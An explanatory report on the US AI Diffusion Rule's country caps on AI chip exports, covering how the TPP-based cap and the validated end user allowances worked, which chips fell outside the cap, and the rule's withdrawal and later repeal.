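# The US AI Diffusion Rule's country caps on AI chips and their withdrawal

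## What the AI Diffusion Rule was and where it came from

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that capped how much computing power, in the form of advanced AI chips, companies could get licences to ship to most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The caps never took practical effect, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced under President Donald Trump that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed on the books, and a year later Congress's audit office, the GAO, still described it as legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). BIS formally repealed the caps on 19 November 2026 in a new rule, which the law firm Morrison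 Foerster summarised the same day in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Export licences, and why they reach chips made in Taiwan

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US government the power to require one. Under the act, according to GAO, the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to move them out of the United States, from one foreign country to another, or from one party to another inside a foreign country.

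BIS publishes in advance how it will treat licence applications. Applicants can normally expect approval under a "presumption of approval" and refusal under a "presumption of denial". A "policy of denial" is stricter and leaves essentially no prospect of approval. Much of what newspapers call an export ban is one of these review policies. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made this point about memory chips for China, where the "prohibition" consisted of a licence requirement plus a presumption of denial. BIS can also write licence exceptions, which let a company ship without applying if it meets set conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule used all of these existing tools and added a numerical threshold at which approval turned into denial.

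A chip may need US permission to be exported even if it never enters the United States. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the leading AI chips, relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, and a finished chip can go straight from Asia to a customer in Europe. The foreign direct product rule brings certain foreign-made goods under US export law because of the American technology used to design or make them.

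The AI Diffusion Rule extended the advanced chip provision of US export controls to shipments to "any location worldwide". Earlier versions had covered only shipments with a link to particular countries. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the regulation's text as reproduced in the policy database AGORA, applies the provision to chips of a controlled type, which include the leading AI chips, if they meet one of two conditions. Either the chip is the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, or it is made in a factory where a major component, such as a piece of chipmaking equipment, is itself a product of such technology. A supplier sending a rack of these chips from Taiwan to a data centre in Warsaw would therefore need a licence or an exception.

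These tests cover almost every advanced chip. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability*, a legal commentary on the first round of chip controls, observed that every high-end chip in the world had some direct or indirect connection to the United States. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, along with the American firm Micron, dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. According to CSIS, Washington could restrict the two Korean companies' sales to China because both use American equipment to make their chips.

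This concentration is a large part of why the controls can be enforced. BIS could not monitor every data centre in the world, but it can impose requirements on a few designers, manufacturers and equipment makers, all of which have a great deal to lose by defying it. BIS has less leverage over chips the further they move from the factory. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), wrote that BIS's use of foreign direct product rules had arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them outside the United States.

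### From controls on China to a worldwide rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was the last in a series of measures that first targeted China. In October 2022 BIS adopted what Gibson Dunn calls a "chokepoint" strategy. It restricted China's access to four things for which Chinese industry depended on the United States and its allies: advanced chips, chipmaking machines, their parts, and the software for designing chips and running the equipment. The main justification was China's use of AI to modernise its military and conduct surveillance.

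Export controls on one country can encourage buyers to go through another. BIS revised the 2022 rule with two more rules in 2023, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, and the October 2023 revision extended the licence requirement well beyond China. The law firm Blank Rome said in *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* that the additional countries presented a risk of diversion to China, meaning that a legitimate-looking buyer there might pass the chips on.

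BIS identified these countries using its existing country table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024), which sorts destinations into lettered groups by type of concern. Group D:1 covers national security, D:4 missile technology and D:5 US arms embargoes. The new licence requirement applied to these three groups, with an exemption for some close partners. It covered the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies, along with Vietnam and several former Soviet states. So when the caps appeared, the Gulf governments had already spent more than a year asking Washington for chips, unlike the governments of Poland, India and Brazil.

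In October 2024 BIS made it easier for large buyers to get chips by extending an older scheme, the validated end user programme, to data centres. An operator could submit to a review of its security and customers, and once BIS had approved it, suppliers could send it chips without applying for a licence each time. BIS cited this programme in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), when it described the good that AI could do in health care, education and food supply. The rule applied the same idea to its caps by letting approved data centre companies receive chips outside them.

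On 2 December 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Commerce released two more rules, which added 140 companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, and placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory. The AI Diffusion Rule came out six weeks later, in the same week as a separate rule that required chip factories to check their customers more carefully.

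BIS extended its chip controls from a list of risky countries to the whole world partly because of evasion. Gibson Dunn reports BIS's view that Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in places where no licence was required. Others could rent time on chips in data centres abroad. Whenever BIS added a country to the list, a subsidiary could move to one not yet on it. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country unless an exception applied, whereas exporters could previously ship them freely unless the destination or the buyer was on a list.

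That reasoning supports a worldwide licence requirement but does not by itself explain a limit on quantity, because BIS could have examined buyers one by one and refused the suspicious ones. The White House gave a second motive in its summary of the rule, writing that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology" and that "the world's AI" should run "on American rails". It also wrote of keeping "frontier training", the production of the most capable models, at home. A cap on a country's total makes more sense given this second motive, since it slows the build-up of very large computing clusters abroad even where nobody suspects smuggling.

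BIS also explained why it wanted to control the most capable models. The rule's preamble cited the US intelligence community's 2024 annual threat assessment, which said that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Because training these models requires large clusters of chips, BIS argued that it also mattered which countries companies might build those clusters in.

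### The three groups of countries

The rule divided the world into three parts, which lawyers and journalists soon called Tiers 1, 2 and 3.

The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 listed allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The White House said that "no restrictions" applied to chip sales to them. This slightly overstated the case, because the sales relied on a licence exception, and the buyer first had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without BIS's permission. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), both the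 buyer and its ultimate parent needed headquarters in a listed country, so an Indian company's data centre in Frankfurt would not have qualified.

The arms-embargoed destinations, Country Group D:5 and Macau, were at the other end. This group has about two dozen members, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Applications to ship there, or to supply a company from one of these places anywhere in the world, faced a presumption of denial, which changed little for China.

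The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, fell into a middle group subject to caps. BIS would presume approval for licences to each country up to a fixed total, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, and would then switch to a policy of denial. Gibson Dunn pointed out that the group placed members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore, beside countries that US officials had long treated as smuggling risks. The firm said they were grouped together because Washington did not believe these governments had yet adopted controls on AI chips like those of the United States and the listed allies.

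The line ran through the middle of the European Union. Only ten of its 27 members were on the list, which left 17 under caps: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. (Gibson Dunn counted Cyprus among the arms-embargoed destinations, but BIS's own table from November 2024 does not.)

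In that table, Austria, Poland, Portugal and several others of the 17 have the same marks as Germany and France for membership of the international agreements on arms, missile, chemical and nuclear exports. Taiwan, which did make the list of allies, has a weaker standing in the table than any of them, so BIS cannot have based the list on its general ranking of trustworthy export partners. It may have included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands because they have a large part in making chips or chipmaking equipment, but that does not explain why it included Spain and not Portugal.

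The rule also affected some countries much more than others. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates already needed licences, so the cap added a condition to an existing process. Poland and Israel went from having no licence requirement to having a national limit. BIS had exempted Israel in 2023 as a close partner.

### The timetable

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a regulation into effect before collecting comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, two days later. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, which was also the last day for comments. Some of the security standards for data centres had a deadline of 15 January 2026. BIS said the delay was needed because the rule placed new global requirements on a fast-moving industry, and companies needed time to learn them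 and respond.

One administration wrote the caps and left the next to decide whether to apply them. At the end of January 2025, the law firm Gibson Dunn told its clients to start preparing for the rule, because it had come out of a broad interagency process and the rivalry with China behind it had not changed with the president. The firm was wrong about the caps, but the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips survived even the formal repeal, as Morrison Foerster noted.

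Alongside the chip controls, the rule created a worldwide licence requirement for the model weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted openly published weights and closed models no more capable than the best open one. Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the computing used to train the most advanced models of the day, so no existing model fell under it.

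### Why the caps matter beyond export law

Export controls normally depend on the item, the buyer and the use. A country cap also makes approval depend on how much other buyers in the same country have already received. Once licensed shipments to Portugal had reached the cap, BIS would have refused a Portuguese cloud company that needed its own licence, even if the company had done nothing wrong. Gibson Dunn called the framework a "sweeping and unprecedented attempt" to regulate the spread of AI technology, and wrote of quotas that "meter access to computing power in most countries".

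Advanced chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so they are among the few ingredients of AI that a government can count. For that reason, proposals for international agreements on AI often include limits on computing power, but governments have rarely tried to set such limits for whole countries. The AI Diffusion Rule is a rare example with a specific figure, which is why it also interests people who don't export goods.

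The rule was a limited test of what states will accept, because the United States set the caps without the capped countries' agreement and withdrew them before using them to refuse anyone a chip. Governments might have responded differently to a cap that they had negotiated and that also bound the United States.

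## How the country cap was measured and set

BIS set the country cap at 790 million TPP (total processing performance), a measure of computing power that it also uses to decide which chips to control. The White House described the cap to the public as a number of chips. Because BIS set the cap in TPP instead, a country could not have gotten more computing power under it by waiting for better chips.

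### The formula

AI chips do most of their work in a step called multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula for TPP starts from how fast a chip can repeat that step. It appears in the technical notes to ECCN 3A090, the entry for AI chips on the US list of controlled items:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform each second. The 2 follows an industry convention of counting each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up the TPP of each.

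The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Many AI chips perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so without a correction, the same chip would look twice as powerful in the 8-bit format.

BIS uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and if different formats produce different TPPs, the highest TPP counts. The speed must be for "dense" calculations. Some chips can skip part of the work when many of the numbers are zero, and manufacturers often advertise the higher "sparse" speed that results, but BIS doesn't count it.

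An exporter can therefore calculate a chip's TPP from its published specifications, without testing the chip. But TPP is a theoretical peak and doesn't account for memory or the network between chips, which both affect how much useful work a data centre can do.

### From TPP to numbers of chips

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and much of 2024, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. According to a footnote, this is the sparse figure, and the dense figure is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying the dense figure by 8 bits gives 15,832 TPP. The 16-bit format gives the same result because the chip performs half as many operations per second on numbers that are twice as long.

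The figure of 50,000 chips comes from dividing the cap of 790 million total processing performance (TPP) by 15,832, the TPP of the faster version of the H100, which gives about 49,900. An "H100-equivalent" is about 15,800 TPP, whatever chip provides it. The faster H100 sits in purpose-built servers. The plug-in card has a TPP of about 12,100, so a country could have bought about 65,000 of those.

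Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, was already on sale when the rule came out. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a comparison of chip generations by the cloud vendor CUDO Compute, lists the Blackwell B200 at 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 10,000 trillion at 4 bits. Both figures give 40,000 TPP. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* indirectly supports the 4-bit figure by reporting that the following generation is 3.5 times as fast in training.

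The following generation is Rubin, the newest Nvidia data centre chip with published specifications. Nvidia lists it at 17,500 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits, which is 140,000 TPP at either precision. The company's June 2026 datasheet lists the same speeds as preliminary. The advertised speed of 50,000 trillion for running models is a sparse figure, so it would not have counted.

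| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips within the cap | Chips within a doubled cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | about 49,900 | about 99,800 |
| B200 | 5,000 trillion | 40,000 | 19,750 | 39,500 |
| Rubin | 17,500 trillion | 140,000 | about 5,640 | about 11,290 |

The cap limited total computing power as BIS measured it, so a country that bought only Rubin chips would have reached it with about a ninth as many chips as a country that bought only H100s. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips, and 78 racks would have used up a country's three-year allowance.

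At 16 bits, however, Rubin reaches only 64,000 TPP. BIS would still have counted it at 140,000 because the highest value applies. A buyer who needed 16-bit calculations would therefore have got less than half as much computing from a cap's worth of Rubins as from a cap's worth of H100s. Total memory would have fallen from about 4 petabytes to 1.6. But Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a certain kind of large model with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell, a slightly bigger gain than the 3.5-fold difference in TPP. TPP is therefore a reasonable approximation, but its accuracy depends on what the buyer wants to do.

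### How the cap would have worked in law

BIS wrote the cap into paragraph (B) of section 742.6(b)(10)(iii) of the export regulations. That section covers how BIS officials review licence applications.

Officials would have presumed approval until the licences for a country added up to 790 million TPP, then applied a policy of denial. Perkins Coie summarises that policy as "will be denied".

The section doesn't cover orders that only partly fit under the cap. Suppose BIS had already licensed 780 million TPP to Portugal, and a Portuguese company then applied for 1,000 H100s. Only about 630 of them would have fitted. Under the text, BIS could have either refused the whole order or licensed part of it.

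The 790 million was a total for 2025 through 2027. The regulation, as AGORA reproduces it, calls this a "permitted cumulative installed base" and specifies that it is not new capacity on top of the previous year's. A country that used its whole allowance in 2025 would have had nothing left for the next two years. The regulation and most of BIS's preamble are clear that the count runs cumulatively from 2025, but one sentence in the preamble refers to chips licensed "in a given calendar year", which on its own would suggest 50,000 chips every year.

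Under the paragraph of the regulation that sets the country cap, BIS adds up the TPP it has licensed, and this total does not go down when a chip breaks. The term "installed base" suggests instead a limit on the chips that a country has at any one time. BIS took that view in the preamble, where it wrote that chips would stop counting if their owners lost, damaged, moved or resold them. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary, repeats the point, but the paragraph that sets the cap does not mention it.

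Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's web page on the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives 1 January 2025 as the starting date, although the preamble says that counting began when the rule took effect, on 13 January. Excluding earlier exports favoured early buyers, because two countries with the same cap could have had very different total numbers of chips.

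The regulation is also unclear about some companies operating abroad. For example, an Indian company's data centre in Frankfurt fits two provisions. It is in a listed ally, which leads to a presumption of approval, but its owner has its headquarters in a capped country, which leads to paragraph (B) and the cap. Germany had no allowance, and the text doesn't settle whether the chips would have counted against India's if the cap did apply.

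BIS set no figure for 2028 or later. It promised to review the caps every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, saying that national security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing. Governments of capped countries therefore knew their limits for three years but had no assurance that these would rise afterwards. This matters for large data centres, which take years to plan and build.

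### Doubling the cap

A government could qualify for a higher cap by assuring the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with US national security interests. BIS could then raise the cap by up to 100%, to a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The same rules would have applied at the higher cap.

The US government kept a lot of discretion over the increase. "Up to" meant that BIS could have granted less than the full amount, and the rule did not specify how much each promise would earn. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet released with the rule, the arrangements would align a country's work on export controls, clean energy and technology security with that of the United States. The regulation mentions only the protection of chips, so a government reading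 both documents might have expected to negotiate about more than smuggling.

Companies could also start the process. If a supplier wanted to sell more chips to a country than the country's cap allowed, BIS asked it to say so in the licence application and to name foreign officials the US government could contact.

BIS created a list, in paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the regulations, for countries that had given assurances. The list was empty at publication. Every capped country started with the same cap of 790 million.

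### One number for every country

BIS called the caps "uniform default country allocations". It did not adjust them for population, economic output, existing data centres or electricity supply, so India and Malta got the same cap.

India has about 1.45 billion people and Malta about 570,000. Under the cap, India could have had one H100 for every 29,000 people and Malta one for every 11, a difference of about 2,500 times. The comparison is a little unfair, since Malta would have struggled to use 50,000 of these chips. At up to 700 watts each, they would draw up to 35 megawatts, excluding cooling.

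Because each country had its own cap, a large federal country was at a disadvantage. Excluding Cyprus, which Mayer Brown lists as arms-embargoed, 16 European Union members were under caps. They had about 130 million people between them and could have imported some 800,000 H100-equivalents in total. India, with eleven times as many people, could have imported 50,000.

BIS did not explain why it gave every country the same cap, and whether that choice makes sense depends on what the cap was for. If the purpose was to stop anyone from building a cluster big enough to train a very advanced model, a single limit is logical, because the same cluster would be as dangerous in Malta as in India, despite their different populations. A single limit also meant that BIS would not have to defend a ranking of around 150 governments.

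The White House, however, gave a different purpose, writing that the cap would keep US technology within reach of foreign governments, health care providers and "other local businesses". India has far more hospitals and businesses than Malta, so a cap meant to cover local needs should have been much larger for India. BIS had both purposes in mind, but an equal cap suits only the first.

### Why 790 million?

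BIS did not explain in the preamble how it derived the country cap. It did explain the allowances for data centre companies it had approved as national validated end users, whose chips did not count towards the cap. These allowances rose from 633 million TPP per company and country in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. BIS wrote that it based them on "an extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models and of how fast those clusters were likely to grow. The allowances were meant to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the most advanced clusters.

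BIS offered only general aims for the country cap. The cap would limit the risk of diversion and encourage data centre companies to seek approval, since approved companies could get many more chips. Those are reasons for a low cap, but they would justify 30,000 or 80,000 chips just as well.

BIS almost certainly set the country cap of 790 million TPP by picking a round number of H100s and converting it into TPP. All nine company allowances are exact multiples of 15,825, which is very nearly the TPP of an H100, and they correspond to 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and so on up to 320,000 chips. The country cap is exactly 50,000 times 15,800. This doesn't explain why BIS chose 50,000 chips.

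BIS may have wanted a country's whole allowance, even if a single buyer got all of it, to fall short of the most advanced clusters. The cap fits this explanation fairly well for early 2025, when 50,000 H100s was slightly more than BIS allowed an approved company. BIS also wrote that its licensing policy would let buyers in capped countries "develop any AI models short of the frontier", meaning any except the most advanced. This explanation is a guess about BIS's reasoning, and the cap stops fitting it later.

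### The cap beside the largest clusters

BIS's company allowances suggest how large it thought the leading clusters were. If an allowance was about 12 months behind the frontier, the one for the first quarter of 2026 is roughly what BIS believed a developer needed for the most advanced models in the first quarter of 2025. That allowance was 1.9 billion TPP, or 120,000 H100s, and a country's entire cap was about 42% of it.

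By the same method, BIS's 2027 allowance of 5.06 billion TPP implies that it expected the leading clusters to be about that size in late 2026, equal to some 320,000 H100s. The cap, still at 790 million TPP, would have been about 16% of that, and a doubled cap about 31%. The cluster sizes are forecasts BIS made in January 2025, not measurements of real data centres.

BIS's own figures also undermine its remark about models short of the frontier. By 2027, a cluster one generation behind the frontier would have needed more than six times a country's cap. A buyer relying on the cap alone would have been several generations behind, even if it were the only buyer in the country.

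Nvidia's current specifications include a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, which total 5.6 billion TPP, or about 350,000 H100-equivalents. This is seven times the country cap and roughly the size BIS expected of frontier clusters in late 2026, but Nvidia now describes it as a standard configuration. Developers can build bigger sites or link several together, so the gap between the cap and the largest clusters of late 2026 is probably wider than BIS forecast.

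Governments are planning on a similar scale. Nvidia is working with the company Noetra on a national AI data centre in Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips, or 3.85 billion TPP. As a listed ally, Japan had no cap. The same project in Poland would have needed almost five times the country's three-year allowance, or well over twice the doubled allowance, unless BIS had approved the owner to receive chips outside the cap.

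## Which chips fell outside the country cap

The country cap of 790 million TPP applied only to chips supplied under a BIS licence for a particular order. Suppliers could also use several other channels, and chips that arrived through those did not count towards the cap, so a country could have used up its cap and kept importing.

BIS planned to count only chips "licensed to each destination", according to AGORA's copy of the regulation, so chips that needed no individual licence would not have counted towards a country's cap. Most of the uncounted chips would probably have gone to validated end users, the data centre companies that BIS approved in advance.

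### National validated end users

A national validated end user was a company approved to receive chips in one named country. Companies from anywhere outside the arms-embargoed destinations could apply, so an Indian company could seek approval in India and a German company could seek it in Poland. The owner of the chips applied, and any other company that operated them needed its own approval.

Each approved company had an allowance that grew until 2027. BIS published the figures in TPP, and the other two columns convert them:

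| Period | Allowance per company per country (TPP) | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 million | 40,000 | 0.8 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 million | 60,000 | 1.2 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 million | 80,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 million | 120,000 | 2.4 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 million | 170,000 | 3.4 |
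| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 million | 220,000 | 4.4 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 | 5.4 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 6.4 |

Each figure is a cumulative limit on everything the company had installed under its approval. From the second quarter of 2026 to the start of 2027, one company's allowance rose by 791 million TPP a quarter, slightly more than a country's entire three-year cap.

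BIS did not limit the number of approved companies, and it wrote in the preamble that several could operate in the same country, each with the full allowance. A company needed a separate approval for each country, and each approval came with its own allowance. A company approved in five countries could have had 1.6 million H100-equivalents across them by 2027.

These allowances cover fewer of the newer chips. The 2027 limit equals about 36,000 Rubin chips, slightly too few for Nvidia's standard 100-megawatt data centre. A copy of Japan's planned national data centre would have fitted within the allowances in Poland from the last quarter of 2026, if its owner had approval.

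On its web page about the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the effect of approval with an imaginary company, ABC. Before ABC is approved, any chips that BIS licenses for it count against the host country's cap. Afterwards, ABC has its own allowance, separate from the country's. BIS did not make clear whether the chips ABC already had would then stop counting against the country's cap. If they did, approving one big buyer could have freed up most of a country's cap for everyone else.

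### What national approval required

In Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security required approved data centres to meet the standards of FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's security scheme for cloud services. An assessor accredited by that scheme had to attest to this every year, even for a data centre in Brazil or India. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

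Several conditions had more to do with China than with the data centre itself. An applicant had to show that it had ended any dependence on AI chips and advanced networking equipment from companies based in arms-embargoed destinations. Even if it had no American owners, it had to follow the US outbound investment rules, which limit American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed destination could not have unescorted access to the data centre.

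BIS also restricted what approved companies could do with their chips. They needed its authorisation to train the most advanced closed models in a capped country. This restriction covered the same models as the rule's licence requirement for model weights, which had a threshold of 10^26 training operations. At 40% of peak speed, a reasonable rate for training, 320,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about nine days, and 50,000 could do so in about two months. The limits on quantity therefore could not have kept such training out of capped countries by themselves. Approved companies could still run models for customers, and they could adapt an advanced model using up to 25% of the computing that went into its original training.

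BIS was inconsistent about whether a company needed its government's help. Section 748.15, which describes the application process, makes government-to-government assurances optional, saying they "may be sought" before BIS grants national approval. But under paragraph 12 of Supplement No. 10, a company from a capped country is eligible only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" with the United States.

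Section 748.15 refers to the government of the country where the data centre would be, while paragraph 12 refers to the government of the company's own country. If an Indian company had wanted to build in Brazil, BIS might have asked Brazil for assurances under section 748.15 and required an arrangement with India under paragraph 12. BIS also didn't define an "arrangement" or explain whether the assurances that could double a country's cap would qualify as one.

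If paragraph 12 meant what it appears to mean, the channel was much smaller. For example, a Polish company could have met every security standard and still been ineligible because Poland had no arrangement with the United States.

### Universal validated end users

Universal approval was for companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in the United States or a listed ally. One authorisation let a company build data centres around the world, except in Macau and the other arms-embargoed destinations, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a US Census Bureau notice to companies that file export declarations.

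BIS limited where these companies could put their chips. The limits were shares of all the AI computing power that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, not fixed numbers of chips. The last column applies the limits to a company with 3 million H100-equivalents.

| Where the chips are | Companies covered | Maximum share | Maximum for the example company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one capped country | All with universal approval | 7% | 210,000 |
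| All countries other than the United States and listed allies | All with universal approval | 25% | 750,000 |
| Everywhere outside the United States | US companies only | 50% | 1.5 million |

These companies could place up to 7% of their capacity in each country, so a company needed to build in at least four capped countries to use its full 25%. The government technology news site MeriTalk described the 7% as applying "in countries around the world", which is easy to misread as a worldwide total.

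The 50% limit applied on top of the other two, so an American company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A British company had to keep three quarters of its computing power in the United States and the listed allies combined, but it didn't have to keep any in Britain and could have put all three quarters in France.

The limits were percentages, so they favored companies that already had a lot of chips. A cloud company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have put only 7,000 in Poland. A company with universal approval would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide to match the 320,000 that a national validated end user could have in 2027. A medium-sized company from a listed ally might therefore have done better to apply for national approval, despite the extra paperwork in each country.

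The percentages also linked a company's growth abroad to its growth at home. For example, a company that had reached the 7% limit in Poland could add one more H100-equivalent there only if it added about 13 elsewhere.

Universal approval was more predictable than national approval. BIS committed to deciding complete universal applications within 30 days, "as appropriate", and to adding no conditions beyond those in Supplement No. 10. It set no deadline for national applications and reserved the right to add requirements depending on location. The security standards were largely the same, but under paragraph 12 a company from the United States or a listed ally needed no arrangement between governments. Microsoft could have qualified to build in Poland without any promise from the Polish government, but a Polish company apparently could not.

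Chips that arrived this way would have belonged to foreign owners. The owner could move them to a data centre in another country after giving BIS 60 days' notice. BIS did not require the owner to notify the government of the country the chips were leaving.

### Small orders

Under an exception BIS called Low Processing Performance, any one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. The limit equals 192 Rubin chips, enough for two of Nvidia's 72-chip racks but not three. Unlike the country cap, the allowance renewed every January, so ten buyers who each used it fully for three years would together have received 807 million TPP, which is more than the cap.

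The White House said that these small orders "do not count against national chip caps". That is consistent with the rule, because both the preamble and the regulation describe a count of licensed chips, and small orders needed no licence. But BIS did not state the exemption as plainly in the preamble as it did for chips sent to manufacturers, and in one place it wrote more broadly that "exports and reexports" of advanced chips would count.

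BIS tried to stop large buyers from splitting their orders. The regulation treats the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a company could not have gained extra allowances by setting up subsidiaries. The limit also covered shipments from all suppliers combined. The Census Bureau's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* adds that exporters could not use the exception for sales through distributors or for transfers within a country. This would have been awkward for a university or hospital that normally bought servers from a local reseller.

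The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) gave buyers from the United States and the listed allies more flexibility by letting them count chips against the limit of another company that would operate them. An American company that owned chips run by 20 local operators could have used 20 allowances.

The small-order exception may not have covered some of the countries that most wanted chips. Section 740.29 makes it available for all destinations and companies except those from arms-embargoed countries. But section 740.2 lists the only exceptions that exporters could use to send these chips to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and the small-order exception is not on that list. On a strict reading, a hospital in Riyadh would have needed a licence for a single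 server, and the server would have counted towards Saudi Arabia's cap. BIS probably didn't intend this, since its preamble describes the exception as open to every country that is not under an arms embargo.

### Other chips that BIS would not have counted

Chips that suppliers sent to private companies for development, production or storage did not count toward the country cap. BIS created this exception to protect supply chains, because a chip may pass through several countries before it reaches a data centre. The companies could not use the chips to train AI models, and firms under government control did not qualify. Exporters had to track how many chips entered and left each facility.

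BIS also extended an older exception to every country outside the arms-embargoed group. It covered powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as high-end gaming cards. Less powerful chips fell outside the cap too, because it applied only to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also packed a lot of processing power into a small area. A large chip with a TPP of 4,000 would not have counted, although four of them have about the same TPP as an H100. The four chips would have been a poor substitute, since they need more networking and usually more electricity.

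Chips from suppliers outside the US licensing system did not count either. The Chinese company Huawei, for example, designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. BIS could claim authority over foreign chips made with American technology, but a Chinese company selling to Malaysia was unlikely to ask Washington for a licence, and BIS could add up only what it had licensed. The cap therefore limited a country's access to chips under US control, but the country could still add computing power from other sources. However, a data centre company that came to depend on Chinese AI chips could not get national or universal approval, and so would have given up a possible 320,000 H100-equivalents.

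Finally, a company could use chips in another country without counting against its own country's cap. A Polish company, for example, could rent computing power in Germany. BIS imposed no new restrictions on using AI models over the internet, but it did restrict training. Before German buyers could receive chips under the exception for listed allies, they had to promise not to rent them to companies from capped countries for training the most advanced closed models.

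### One country's total

To see how much these channels could add up to, suppose that by 2027 a capped country has used its whole cap and has two national validated end users, both at their limit. An American cloud company with 3 million H100-equivalents worldwide has placed 7% of them there, and 100 small buyers have each bought the maximum for one year.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
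|---|---|---|
| Country cap | 50,000 | 4.7% |
| Two national validated end users | 640,000 | 59.8% |
| One US company with universal approval | 210,000 | 19.6% |
| 100 small buyers, one year | 170,000 | 15.9% |
| **Total** | **1,070,000** | **100%** |

The country could have had more than 21 times its cap without breaking the rule. The total would have risen to 1.41 million if the small buyers had bought the maximum in all three years, and a third national validated end user would have added another 320,000. No provision limited the total across all channels, so BIS could have controlled it only indirectly, by deciding which companies to approve.

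Few countries would have come near this figure. Reaching it would have required BIS to approve two companies, both companies to be able to pay for and power hundreds of thousands of chips, and 100 separate buyers to want 1,700 H100s each. Without the two national companies, perhaps because the government has no arrangement with Washington, the total drops to 430,000. If, in addition, the American company builds elsewhere and only ten small buyers remain, the total is 67,000 H100-equivalents, three quarters of them under the cap.

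The cap would therefore have mattered most in countries with no approved companies. It might have made little difference to a country with a large market, cheap electricity and good relations with the United States. This also complicates the comparison between India and Malta, since India was much more likely to attract cloud companies and produce its own applicants.
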